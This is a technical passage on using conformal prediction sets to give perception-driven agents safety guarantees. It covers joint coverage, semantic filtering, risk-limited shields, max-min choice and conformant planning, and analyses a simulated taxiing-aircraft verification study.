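Decision rules usually depend on more than one property. Suppose the vehicle also has a range sensor, and a second network uses its readings to classify the nearest thing on the track as near, far or absent. The full state is now a pair, such as (person, near), and the agent's beliefs are all true only if both prediction sets contain their true labels.

If the engineers calibrate each network separately at miss rate α, the joint coverage is at least 1 − 2α. With α = 0.05, the camera's set misses at most 50 frames in 1,000, and so does the sensor's set. If each misses 50 and these are always different frames, 100 frames have a miss and joint coverage is 90%. If the two networks always missed on the same frames, joint coverage would be 95%, but the engineers can't assume this.

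Bortolotti and colleagues state the rule for any number of properties, which is to add up the separate miss rates. With ten properties, each set needs a miss rate of 0.005 to keep the total at 0.05. This lower miss rate makes every set larger and requires at least 199 calibration examples for each property.

Calibrating both properties together avoids the loss. For each calibration frame, the engineers score the true camera label and the true range label, and keep the larger score. They set one threshold from these larger scores in the usual way. For a new frame, each set includes every label whose score does not exceed that threshold. Both true labels are included exactly when the larger of their scores is within the threshold, which happens with probability at least 1 − α by the usual ranking argument. The same method works for ten properties, using the largest of ten scores.

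This requires calibration frames with the true label of every property, which Bortolotti and colleagues say are rarely available, so they calibrate each property separately by default. A single threshold also works badly when one network is much better than the other. If the camera network's true labels often score around 0.8 and the range network's never score above 0.3, the camera scores determine the threshold, and the range sets include many labels that a separate calibration would have excluded. Rescaling the scores helps, as long as the engineers fix the scaling before they calibrate.

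Bortolotti and colleagues also use *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most one when the candidate label is correct, so a large value is evidence against the label. With e-values, their guarantee for the joint set does not weaken as the number of properties grows. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, whatever the dependence between them. But averaging dilutes the evidence, so if only one of ten properties looks wrong, its e-value must be ten times as large as it would need to be alone to exclude the combination.

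All the sets so far consist of every combination of the separate labels. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) instead scores each complete state as one minus the probability of the whole combination. The resulting set can contain (clear, absent) and (person, near) without also containing (clear, near). The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no property, but the program does not have to examine them all. If a state needs a probability of at least 0.02, at most 50 states can qualify, because their probabilities sum to at most one. With a poor network, the cut-off may be so low that the list becomes too long to compute.

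### Running a program on sets

Applying the belief rules to every state in the set is a simple case of a general technique for *neurosymbolic* programs, which combine neural networks with ordinary symbolic code. These programs can process sets of labels instead of single labels. If the input set contains the true input, the set of all possible outputs contains the true output.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen et al., 2025) illustrates this with a handwritten ledger. A program counts the entries above five dollars, and the network returns the prediction sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7} for the four digits. The first digit doesn't count, the last two do, and the second counts only if it is an 8, so the program outputs the set {2, 3}. This set is certain to contain the right count only if all four prediction sets contain the true digits, so the joint coverage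 of the four digits limits the coverage that can be guaranteed for the count.

Running the program on every combination of labels would give the output, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five images with four possible labels each give 1,024. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) instead uses *abstract interpretation*, a standard method of program analysis that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values. A description might record only that a digit lies between 0 and 8, and the program adds and compares such ranges directly.

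A description of a prediction set may add values but must never omit any, so it preserves coverage but can lose precision. For example, describing the set {0, 8} as the range from 0 to 8 adds 4, which the network had excluded. A rule that checks whether the digit is below 4 or above 7 would return "true" for the set but "unknown" for the range. Ramalingam and colleagues' method lets engineers measure each module's uncertainty separately and then combine the modules. It also handles structured values such as lists. They tested it on programs that process handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and report that the sets met the coverage guarantee and were reasonably sized.

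If the whole program is available in advance, they also apply conformal prediction to intermediate results, which removes some of the imprecision. A verified decision layer meets that condition because its program must be written before it can be verified. *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (Luo and Zhou, 2024) treats a numerical case of the same problem, constructing intervals for the sum or average of several unknown quantities. However, calibrating a later result directly limits which rules the guarantee covers. If the engineers calibrate only on whether there is an obstacle, they have no guarantee for a rule that distinguishes people from objects.

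Barnaby and colleagues measured the clearest benefit of running programs on sets, although their task was to find programs, not to control an agent. Their tool searches for a program that fits a user's examples. If the network misreads an image, a search based on single labels can reject the correct program because the program's output on the misread image doesn't match the user's example. A search based on sets keeps the program as long as the example's output is among the program's possible outputs. On 112 tasks, the tool found the intended program 98% of the time, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, while earlier methods found it at most 65% of the time. The study assumes that the prediction sets have coverage.

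The tool also works backwards from facts about the whole ledger to individual digits. Suppose the user says that exactly two digits in the ledger are below 4. The third and fourth digits cannot be below 4, so the second must be 0, and the tool can discard 8 as a candidate for it.

### Deleting states that cannot occur

An agent can use background knowledge in the same way. Suppose the range sensor's label should be "absent" if and only if the track is clear. The camera returns {clear, person} and the range network returns {near, far}. Of the four combinations, the agent deletes (clear, near) and (clear, far) because they violate this rule. Both remaining combinations, (person, near) and (person, far), include a person, so the agent now believes `obstacle`, which was unknown from the camera's set alone.

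Ledaguenel and colleagues call this *semantic filtering*. They write the knowledge as a logical formula and remove every state that violates it. If the true state always satisfies the formula, filtering never removes it, so coverage stays the same while the sets shrink or keep their size. Checking a state takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so filtering adds little computation. If the true state violates the formula in a fraction ε of cases, coverage can fall by at most ε, to 1 − α − ε.

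Filtering can also leave no combinations. If the camera returns {clear} and the range network returns {near}, the background knowledge rules out the only combination. Assuming that knowledge is correct, at least one network's prediction set omits the true label, and the agent should raise the alarm for an empty set.

The same paper describes *semantic conditioning*, which puts the knowledge into the score. The method sets the probability of every impossible state to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and calibrates with the new probabilities. This suits networks whose training already used the formula in this way, because their probabilities before conditioning may no longer be informative. The computation is intractable for some formulas but manageable for those that compile into a suitable circuit. *COLEP* also joins learned concepts to a reasoning component that encodes knowledge,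 aiming to keep coverage when an adversary makes small changes to the input.

Bortolotti and colleagues study models that recognise several properties and then use logic to infer a final label from them. Their method, COCOCO, builds one prediction set for the combination of properties and another for the final label. It then uses each set to prune the other, and one pass of pruning is always enough. For example, a model might read two digits and report their sum. If the digit sets are {4, 5} and {6, 7}, and the set for the sum is {11, 13}, pruning keeps only the pairs (4, 7) and (5, 6), because the other pairs have sums outside the set, and removes 13, because no pair adds up to it.

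They compared COCOCO with Ramalingam and colleagues' method, which prunes only the final labels. Both kinds of set had a target coverage of 90%, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the size and coverage of the property sets for one of the two models they tested.

| Data | Size before pruning | Size after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.30 | 2.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
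| Restaurant reviews | 75.06 | 53.49 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Animals and vehicles | 6.33 | 5.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Pairs of digits | 100.00 | 12.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Coverage fell in every row because the set for the final label sometimes misses the true label, and pruning with it can then delete the true properties too. If the two sets have miss rates α and β and the logical knowledge is sound, coverage after pruning is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α − β, which is 80% here. All four results are above that. Pruning with true background knowledge alone does not reduce coverage, so an engineer should treat the two kinds of pruning separately when adding up the miss rates.

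Incomplete knowledge weakens the guarantee. In the animal and vehicle data, the listed properties cannot distinguish a dog from a horse or a car from a truck, so the logic recovers the right label from the right properties only 80% of the time. This lowers the guaranteed coverage of the final label to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%. The measured coverage was 89%, so the guarantee was very loose in this case.

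The digit model had a different fault. It was trained only on the final labels, and it had learned to get many of them right while misreading the digits. Calibration revealed this because the digit set had to include all 100 possible pairs to reach its coverage target. If a decision rule had used the model's best guesses for the digits instead, nothing would have indicated that they were unreliable.

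### Set-valued beliefs in agent languages

No agent programming language appears to implement beliefs based on conformal prediction sets, which fits the gap Agiollo and Omicini found in their survey.

Some symbolic planners represent uncertain perception with a confidence for each statement. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, describe a simulated robot that stacks objects on a table. Its perception component assigns a number between 0 and 1 to statements such as "this block is on that one", and the planner has the robot look more closely when confidence is low. The robot succeeded in 94%, 90% and 88% of trials on three tasks, with 50 trials each. Gathering information helps, and an agent with prediction sets could do it too. However, Wu and Yu say that their theoretical guarantee fails when the confidences are poorly calibrated, whereas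 conformal coverage does not have this weakness.

An existing BDI language could probably use prediction sets without modification. The abstraction engine, which already turns sensor readings into beliefs, would receive the set, check that it is not empty, apply the belief rules to each state in the set, and pass on only the facts that hold in every state. The belief base can already store such facts. A belief such as "clear or person" would need its own name, such as `no_object`, because the base cannot store an "or".

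The existing model checkers would still apply. For the beliefs `clear` and `obstacle`, they already explore the executions in which the agent holds one, both or neither. Holding neither corresponds to an unknown track. The agent can now hold both only if an empty prediction set got past the alarm.

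## Choosing an action that every state in the set allows

So far the track vehicle could only proceed or stop. Suppose it can also creep forward at walking pace. With the prediction set {clear, person} it must not proceed, but the beliefs in its program do not determine whether creeping is acceptable. Engineers can decide this with a shield, which quantifies the risk of each action. They first build the shield for an agent that always knows the true state, then extend it to an agent that has only a set of possible states.

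### The shield for an agent that sees perfectly

The engineers model the vehicle and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. They mark some states, such as a collision, as unsafe. For each state and action they compute

σ(s, a) = min over π of Σ P(s, a, s′) · P(unsafe within n steps from s′, following π),

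where the sum runs over all next states s′, and π is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. So σ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and then makes the best possible choices for n more steps. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) is at most λ, the *shield risk limit*.

Take creeping towards a person, with n = 1. Suppose creeping hits the person at once with probability 0.01. Otherwise the vehicle ends up close to the person and must act again. Its best action there is to stop, which fails with probability 0.02. The risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03. The other figures in this table are invented in the same spirit, with λ = 0.05:

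| True state | Proceed | Creep | Stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | proceed, creep, stop |
| person | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | creep, stop |
| object | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 | stop |

Creeping is riskier towards a branch because a person can step aside.

For a longer lookahead, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With no steps left, an unsafe state has risk 1 and every other state has risk 0. For each additional step, the risk of a safe state is the average risk of its possible next states, under the action that makes that average smallest. Scarbro and colleagues use PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, for this calculation, with one query for each state-action pair.

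Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. These shields always allow at least one action, even where the safest action will probably end in a collision. Scarbro and colleagues apply the same limit λ in every state, which lets them bound the risk over a whole run, at least for an agent with perfect perception. However, in some states, called *stuck states*, no action meets the limit.

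### Requiring every state to agree

An agent with a prediction set lists the actions allowed in each state of the set and keeps those that appear in every list. For {clear, person}, the vehicle may creep or stop. For {person, object}, or for all three labels, it may only stop. It may proceed only when the set is {clear}, as the guard `B clear` already required.

Under the three-valued reading of beliefs, the agent believes that creeping is allowed only if every state in the set allows it. A BDI program could therefore test this with a guard such as `B allowed(creep)`. In terms of risk, an action is allowed if its largest σ over the states in the set is at most λ.

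The guarantee for one decision has a short proof. Let C be the prediction set, s* the true state, and a any action that every state in C allows.

- If s* is in C, then s* allows a, because every state in C does.
- So s* can forbid a only if s* is not in C.
- Therefore P(s* allows a) ≥ P(s* is in C) ≥ 1 − α.

The bound holds however the agent picks among the surviving actions, whether it takes the fastest, picks at random or makes the worst possible choice. The actual probability may be higher than the bound, since a set that misses the true state can still lead to an acceptable action.

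The action's risk is at most λ when the set contains the true state and at most 1 when it does not, so the average risk over frames is at most λ + (1 − λ)α. This bound is 0.0975 when λ and α are both 0.05. An engineer who sets λ very low but leaves α at 0.05 gains little, because nearly all of the bound then comes from frames where the set misses the true state.

These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames. Scarbro and colleagues present the one-step guarantee as a goal for their agent and do not claim to have proved it in operation, because the shield changes which states the agent visits and therefore which images it sees. The second assumption, built into σ, is that after the first action the agent sees the true state and makes the best possible choices, although the actual agent cannot see the true state.

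### Checking the sets before deployment

The one-step proof requires an action that every state in the set allows, and there may not be one. Before deployment, someone has to verify that every prediction set that can occur leads either to such an action or to a *fallback action* that is safe from all the states in the set. For the vehicle, this means checking seven non-empty sets, and stopping is allowed in all of them.

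The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of states. Scarbro and colleagues' taxiing aircraft has five possible positions relative to the centreline and three possible headings, which makes 15 states and 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 non-empty sets. If perception returns one set of positions and one set of headings, and the agent considers every combination of the two, only 31 × 7 = 217 non-empty sets are possible. For ten yes-or-no properties, the same restriction reduces the number of sets from more than 10³⁰⁰ to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

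Most of this enumeration is unnecessary. Adding a state to a set can only remove allowed actions, so if the set of all states has an allowed action, every smaller set has one too. Otherwise, the engineers can use the fact that a stuck set contains, for each action, a state that forbids it. Picking one such state per action gives a stuck subset with no more states than there are actions. With three actions, the engineers therefore need to test only the sets of one, two or three states, of which the aircraft has 15 + 105 + 455 = 575. If none of those is stuck, none of the 32,767 is.

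Scarbro and colleagues point out that the size of a shield over sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and suggest computing it during operation, only for the sets that occur. This saves a great deal of computation, but it detects a set with no action that every state allows only when the agent has already reached it. It therefore doesn't replace checking for such sets beforehand.

The decision program can stay small if the shield passes it only the list of allowed actions. With three actions, there are eight possible lists, and a model checker can check them all. The checker should verify that the program never takes an action missing from the list and that it takes the fallback whenever the list is empty.

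None of this tests the transition probabilities. If the engineers have assumed better brakes than the vehicle has, σ is wrong in every row, and even perfect coverage will not correct it. However, the construction does not need a model of how a given state produces a camera image, which would be very hard to build.

### When the states disagree

Even if each state in a set allows some action, there may be no action that they all allow. This happens in the taxiing model, where the aircraft always moves forward and can go straight, turn left or turn right. It takes the action the controller chose with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or rotates too far to one side.

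Suppose the aircraft is at the far left edge and perception cannot tell whether it is angled left or right. Counting only failures in the very next step, the model gives these risks:

| Far left of the centreline | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angled left | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Angled right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With λ = 0.2, the first state allows only a right turn and the second allows everything except a right turn, so no action is allowed in both. On the centreline, the same doubt about heading does not yet matter, because going straight has an immediate risk of 0.05 in both cases.

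Scarbro and colleagues list several things an agent might do when it is stuck: take another reading, go straight, halt or alert a human operator. They don't study how to design the fallback, but for a verified agent the proof should cover it, because a fallback is also an action with its own risk in each state. Halting suits a track vehicle, though less so when another vehicle is close behind, and an aircraft in flight can't halt at all. Calling an operator takes time, and the engineers have to calculate the risk of what the agent does while it waits.

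If the fallback meets the limit λ in every state of the set, the one-step guarantee covers it like any other action. If no action does, the agent can take the one whose worst risk over the set is smallest, a rule that Scarbro and colleagues use as one way to choose among allowed actions. The chosen action can still be very risky. At the far left edge, the rule picks the right turn, which has a worst risk of 0.90, against 0.95 for the others. It would be wiser to keep the aircraft from getting there. A different λ or a longer lookahead changes how often the agent has no allowed action, and an analysis before deployment can show the designers how often to expect this.

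Even if each reading has good coverage, a fallback that takes new readings until one allows the action may not be safe. Suppose the vehicle has stopped for a person and keeps taking frames until one returns {clear}. If each frame independently has a 5% chance of wrongly returning {clear}, the chance that at least one of 20 frames does so is 64%.

### Acting only on a single label

A simpler rule, which needs no risk calculation, is for the agent to act when the prediction set has exactly one member and ask a person otherwise. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) made this rule well known in robotics with a system called KnowNo. KnowNo's sets contain possible next steps, not states of the world. A language model proposes four steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and conformal prediction decides which of the five to keep. If the robot is told to put "the bowl"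 in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should end up with two options and ask which bowl is meant.

The person picks the right option if it is in the set and otherwise halts the robot. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the right option, so coverage of 1 − α gives a task completion rate of at least 1 − α. Ren and colleagues state this result for a single calibration dataset, with 99% confidence over the draw of its 400 examples. The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly.

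The drawback of this rule is that the robot may ask many questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps the rule but trains the language model to produce smaller sets. The training penalises incorrect actions in the set, but only when the set also contains the correct one. They tested a small model on missions in a simulated grid world with six possible actions, at a target coverage of 95%. Without fine-tuning, the sets always contained all six actions, so the robot asked at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and their method cut it to 9.7%. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49.8% with theirs, so about half still needed a person at least once.

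The rule suits tasks where nobody can write down a reliable transition model, a person is available to help, and the robot can wait. It would ignore much of the information in the sets if applied to the track vehicle's states. Given {person, object}, the vehicle would ask which of the two is ahead, even though it has to stop either way.

### Taking the best worst case

The shield treats every unsafe state alike and has no view on which of the allowed actions is best. An agent can take account of both if the designers give each combination of action and state a *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is. It then finds the lowest utility of each action over the states in the set, and takes the action for which this is highest. Here are some invented utilities for the vehicle:

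| Action | clear | person | object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Creep | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Stop | 40 | 80 | 80 |

For {clear, person} the worst cases are −1,000, 60 and 40, so the vehicle creeps. For {person, object} it stops.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give the strongest argument for this *max-min* rule in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Their agent states, with each action, a utility it will reach with probability at least 1 − α (called *value at risk* in finance), and wants that stated utility to be as high as possible on average. They prove that if the agent knows only that its sets have average coverage, no other rule offers a better guarantee against the least favourable distribution of the data. Roughly, under such a distribution, the true state can always be the worst one in the set for the agent's chosen action.

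They also prove that the best policy for this aim always takes the form of the max-min rule applied to a prediction set designed for the purpose. The ideal sets depend on the utilities and may differ from any set produced by thresholding a score. Their method for building these sets, Risk-Averse Calibration, gave a better trade-off between safety and utility than existing conformal methods in tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation.

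The max-min rule has two weaknesses for a verified agent. It always returns an action, even if the best worst case is very bad. Value at risk also ignores what happens in the remaining fraction α of cases, so it treats hitting a person in those cases the same as scratching a bumper. When all three labels are in the set, max-min chooses to creep because the worst case for creeping is 50 and the worst case for stopping is 40, but the shield forbids creeping towards an object. It works well to have the shield remove actions first and then let max-min choose among the rest.

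### One plan that works from every state

The shield approves a single action on the assumption that the agent will know the true state afterwards. In the earlier example, the aircraft is on the centreline with an unknown heading, and going straight is the only sensible action in both possible states. If the aircraft still can't tell its heading after that step, it has to go straight again, which takes it to one edge or the other. At the third step, every action fails in one of the two cases, even if the aircraft carries out each command perfectly. The shield can allow the first step because it assumes that the aircraft will know its heading before the third.

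*Conformant planning* looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the initial set, without further observation. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) applies it to a simulated household robot. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, gives a probability for each relevant fact, such as whether the cabinet is open. The system collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold, then passes them to a conformant planner. When the robot has to fetch a bowl it can't see, the first step of the plan is to open the cabinet, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

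They compared this with a system that plans from the single most likely state:

| Tasks | Success, single state | Success, set of states | Planner calls, single state | Planner calls, set of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 0.0% | 66.7% | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The gains are large, but the initial plan does not explain all of them. Both systems produced a valid first plan equally often, in 50.0% of trials on medium tasks and 22.2% on hard tasks. The robot also combines observations over time and replans when an action looks unsafe or the plan has become unlikely to succeed, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

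These sets are not conformal. Azran and Keren (2026) point out in a closely related paper, *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, that the total probability of such a set equals its coverage only if the underlying probabilities are well calibrated. A conformal set of initial states would remove that condition. The plan would then be valid from the true starting state with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the symbolic model of the actions is right. This one guarantee covers the whole plan because the plan doesn't depend on any later reading.

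Such plans are hard to find, and often none exists, as with the aircraft. In the worst case the search takes exponential time. The approach seems best suited to slow tasks with reversible actions, where opening a cabinet unnecessarily wastes only a few seconds.

### Gathering more information first

When a set is too large to act on, the agent can also try to shrink it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this before involving a person. The system translates natural-language instructions into temporal logic, one symbol at a time. If the first language model's prediction set has several members, a second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the symbols in both. If more than one symbol is left, the system asks the user for help, and if none is left, it halts. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once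 from 36.5% to 4%.

A track vehicle with two cameras could do the same, but the intersection misses the true state if either set does. The two miss rates therefore add up, as they do for several properties. Lowering them to compensate enlarges both sets, which somewhat reduces the benefit of intersecting them. The two images also have to show the same state, and a person can walk onto the track between frames.

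Creeping forward also gathers information, because it brings the camera closer. The shield allows it when the prediction set is {clear, person}, so the vehicle can get a better view without exceeding its risk limit or calling anyone.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would object that all these rules discard the probabilities. The set {clear, person} is the same whether the network assigns "person" a probability of 0.20 or 0.80. With the utilities above, creeping has the higher expected utility at 0.20 (68 against 48 for stopping), but stopping does at 0.80 (72 against 62). Max-min selects creeping in both cases.

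A more serious problem is that the set can leave out a dangerous state. In the dusk frame described earlier, the network assigned 0.84 to clear, 0.10 to person and 0.06 to object, and at α = 0.1 the set was {clear}. The vehicle may then proceed, and proceeding is the max-min choice. But the expected utility of proceeding is 84 − 100 − 6 = −22, while that of creeping is about 68. The Bayesian agent is therefore more cautious here, because its calculation gives heavy weight to the 10% chance of hitting a person, which max-min ignores once person is excluded from the set.

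The Bayesian side also has a theorem. Kiyani and colleagues note that if a forecast is calibrated, an agent that wants the highest expected utility cannot do better than to choose as if the forecast were correct. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives a particular list of probabilities, the states occur with exactly those frequencies.

But a network's probabilities may be far from the true frequencies. If people are on the track in 30% of frames that look like the dusk one, or in 0.1% of them, the figure of −22 is meaningless. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues' language model, before fine-tuning, gave high confidence to a wrong action in every validation question. Conformal coverage holds even for a model like that.

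This reply does not solve the problem in the dusk frame, where the vehicle would still drive on. Calibrating each state separately, with a low miss rate for people, would include the person in more of these sets. Engineers can also recalibrate the probabilities on held-out data, which is feasible with three labels but much harder with thousands of states.

An agent can use both the prediction set and the network's probabilities, because the one-step proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions. The shield can remove every action that some state in the set forbids, and the agent can then choose the remaining action with the highest expected utility. In the dusk frame, all three actions remain, and the vehicle creeps. If the network's probabilities are wrong, the vehicle may choose a poor action, but the probability that the true state allows it is still at least 1 − α.

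## Two tests on a simulated taxiing aircraft

The one-step argument gives the probability that an allowed action is acceptable, but not how often an aircraft will leave the taxiway or how often the shield will allow no action. Scarbro and colleagues calculated both for a simulated taxiing aircraft over runs of up to 30 steps. In 2026, two members of their team compared the conformal shield with a method that takes earlier readings into account and uses probabilities instead of sets.

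### A robot in place of an aircraft

In the 2025 experiment, a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot with a colour camera, stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway in the Gazebo robotics simulator. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and angles and saved 5,500 images, each with the robot's true position and angle. They used 60% of the images to train the perception network, 10% for validation during training, 15% (825 images) to calibrate the prediction sets and another 15% to test them.

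The network has two outputs, one for the five positions and one for the three headings that make up the 15 states described earlier. To vary the training images, the team flipped some from left to right. A flipped image needs its left and right labels swapped, but the paper does not mention this step. A network trained without it would tend to confuse the two sides of the taxiway.

The coverage targets were 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995. With 825 calibration images, the threshold for the strictest target is the 822nd smallest score, so only three scores lie above it. Under the Beta distribution described earlier, the true miss rate of a set calibrated this way could easily be between about 0.1% and 1.1%, although the target is 0.5%.

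Scarbro and colleagues do not say whether they calibrated position and heading jointly. They cite the standard algorithm, which handles one label at a time. The 2026 comparison, which reuses their network, considers every combination of one set of positions and one set of headings. That is consistent with separate calibration, but a single shared threshold would produce sets of the same shape. If they calibrated the two separately, the guarantees for the complete state are 90%, 98% and 99%, which are lower than the targets.

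### Putting a table of predicted sets into a model checker

To test the shield, Scarbro and colleagues used the PRISM model checker to calculate the probabilities of failure, instead of driving the robot through the simulator thousands of times and counting the failures. PRISM can't process camera images, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table.

The table comes from running the calibrated network on the test images and counting how often each true state led to each prediction set. Dividing each count by the number of images of that state gives the probability of that set. At each step, the PRISM model uses these probabilities to draw a random prediction set for the aircraft's true state. The shield filters the actions using that set, the controller picks one of the remaining actions, and the aircraft moves to a new true state.

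An invented table shows how this works for one step. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left edge and angled left, and perception always gets the position right but sometimes gets the heading wrong. The allowed actions and the risks come from the earlier one-step example, with λ = 0.2.

| Heading set | Share of frames | Allowed actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| {left} | 0.90 | right turn | fails with probability 0.10 |
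| {left, right} | 0.08 | none | stuck |
| {right} | 0.02 | straight, left turn | fails with probability 0.95 |

The aircraft fails with probability 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.11. It gets stuck with probability 0.08 and carries on with probability 0.81. If the network gives only its best guess instead of a set, and that guess is right in half of the ambiguous frames, the aircraft fails with probability 0.15 and carries on with probability 0.85. Both probabilities are higher because the aircraft never gets stuck.

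PRISM repeats this calculation for every state and every step. On average, PRISM took less than 0.01 seconds for a run of one step and between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for a run of 30. Raising the coverage target from 0.95 to 0.99 made the model larger and slower to check, but raising it to 0.995 made it faster to check. At very high coverage, many sets contain nearly every state, so fewer distinct sets occur.

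The calculation is exact, but it uses a table estimated from 825 test images. If these divide evenly among the 15 states, each state has 55. A set that perception returns in 1% of a state's frames then has a 58% chance of never appearing in the table, in which case PRISM will assign it zero probability. At a target of 0.995, only about four misses are expected across all the test images for a given output, so the most dangerous entries in the table depend on a handful of images.

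PRISM also draws the set at each step independently of the last one. A real camera that misreads a patch of worn paint will probably misread it again in the next frame, so errors may come in streaks that the model almost never produces. Several wrong turns in a row could take the aircraft off the edge where a single one would not.

### Worst-case, random and safest choices

Each run starts with the aircraft on the centreline, facing straight ahead. The run succeeds if the aircraft completes the planned number of steps without failing or getting stuck. Scarbro and colleagues tried shield safety levels of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which correspond to risk limits λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Combining these levels with the coverage targets gives nine shields.

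A shield usually leaves the controller some choice, so they analysed each one with three kinds of controller. The *random* controller picks any allowed action with equal probability. The *safest* controller takes the allowed action whose highest risk over the set is lowest. For the *worst case*, PRISM searches all ways of choosing among the allowed actions to find the most harmful.

The worst-case result matters most for a decision layer whose rules may change, because it holds for any controller that obeys the shield. It is probably too pessimistic for most controllers. PRISM's search can use the aircraft's true state, which is unavailable to a real controller, to pick the most harmful allowed action in that state. PRISM also searches separately for the highest probability of failure, the highest probability of getting stuck and the lowest probability of success. Each may come from a different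 way of choosing actions, so the three probabilities need not add up to one.

### Failing less often and getting stuck more often

Failures and stuck runs both become more likely as runs get longer. Raising the coverage target made failures rarer, but it also enlarged the prediction sets. With larger sets, it was more likely that no action suited every state in the set, so the aircraft got stuck more often.

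A stricter safety level had a similar effect, because it allows fewer actions in each state. At 0.95 coverage, though, it only slightly increased the probability of getting stuck, and the probability of failure still fell, so the shield must have been removing dangerous actions. This is harder to tell at higher coverage, because some of the fall in failures comes from runs getting stuck before they could fail.

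For comparison, the team modelled an aircraft that uses the network's single best guess and a shield that assumes this guess is correct. The conformal shield generally failed less often than this baseline. It completed more runs at 0.95 coverage but fewer at 0.99 and 0.995, because at those levels the aircraft was very likely to get stuck.

According to Scarbro and colleagues, the baseline can't get stuck because every state has at least one allowed action. This gives it an advantage in any count of completed runs. In such a count, stopping halfway along the taxiway is no better than driving off it. How much getting stuck actually hurts the conformal shield depends on the fallback action, which the experiment leaves out.

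The claim that every state has an allowed action seems to conflict with the published model at the strictest safety level. At the far left edge, angled left, the best action is a right turn, which fails 10% of the time. If it succeeds, the aircraft faces straight ahead but is still at the edge, where every action fails at least 5% of the time. The risk over these two steps is at least 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. The paper's shield looks five steps ahead, so it should forbid every action in this state, even with perfect perception.

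A possible explanation is that the PRISM program divides each movement of the aircraft into five steps: perceiving the position, perceiving the heading, choosing an action, perturbing it and moving. A lookahead of five such steps would cover only one movement, and its risk of 0.10 is just within the limit. The shield's lookahead would then be considerably shorter than its description suggests.

### A rival that remembers earlier readings

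The table of predicted sets gives each set one exact probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* criticises safety guarantees that depend on a single known distribution of this kind, and proposes models that give each probability as a range. The method that the two researchers compared with the conformal shield in 2026 uses such ranges while the agent is running.

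Their method uses the network's best guess instead of a prediction set, and estimates how often that guess is wrong. The engineers count how often each true state leads to each guess in a set of labelled images, and calculate a confidence interval for each rate. For example, if 5 out of 55 images of a state lead to a particular wrong guess, the 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 3% to 20%. If none do, it runs from zero to about 6.5%.

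The agent then keeps a belief about where it is. In this method, a *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each state, not a statement in a BDI program's database. After each action, the agent shifts the probabilities according to its model of how the aircraft moves. After each reading, it updates them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from new evidence. Because the agent has only ranges for the error rates, it computes a range of beliefs.

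The shield tests an action against the belief in this range that is least favourable to that action. It allows the action if, under that belief, the true state allows it with probability at least β, a threshold that the designer chooses.

The two researchers illustrate this with a world that has two states and never changes. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

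0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at β = 0.6.

If the same reading arrives a second time, the lowest probability rises to about 0.67, and the shield now allows the action. A conformal shield whose set for that reading is {1, 2} blocks the action however often the reading recurs, because it evaluates each frame separately.

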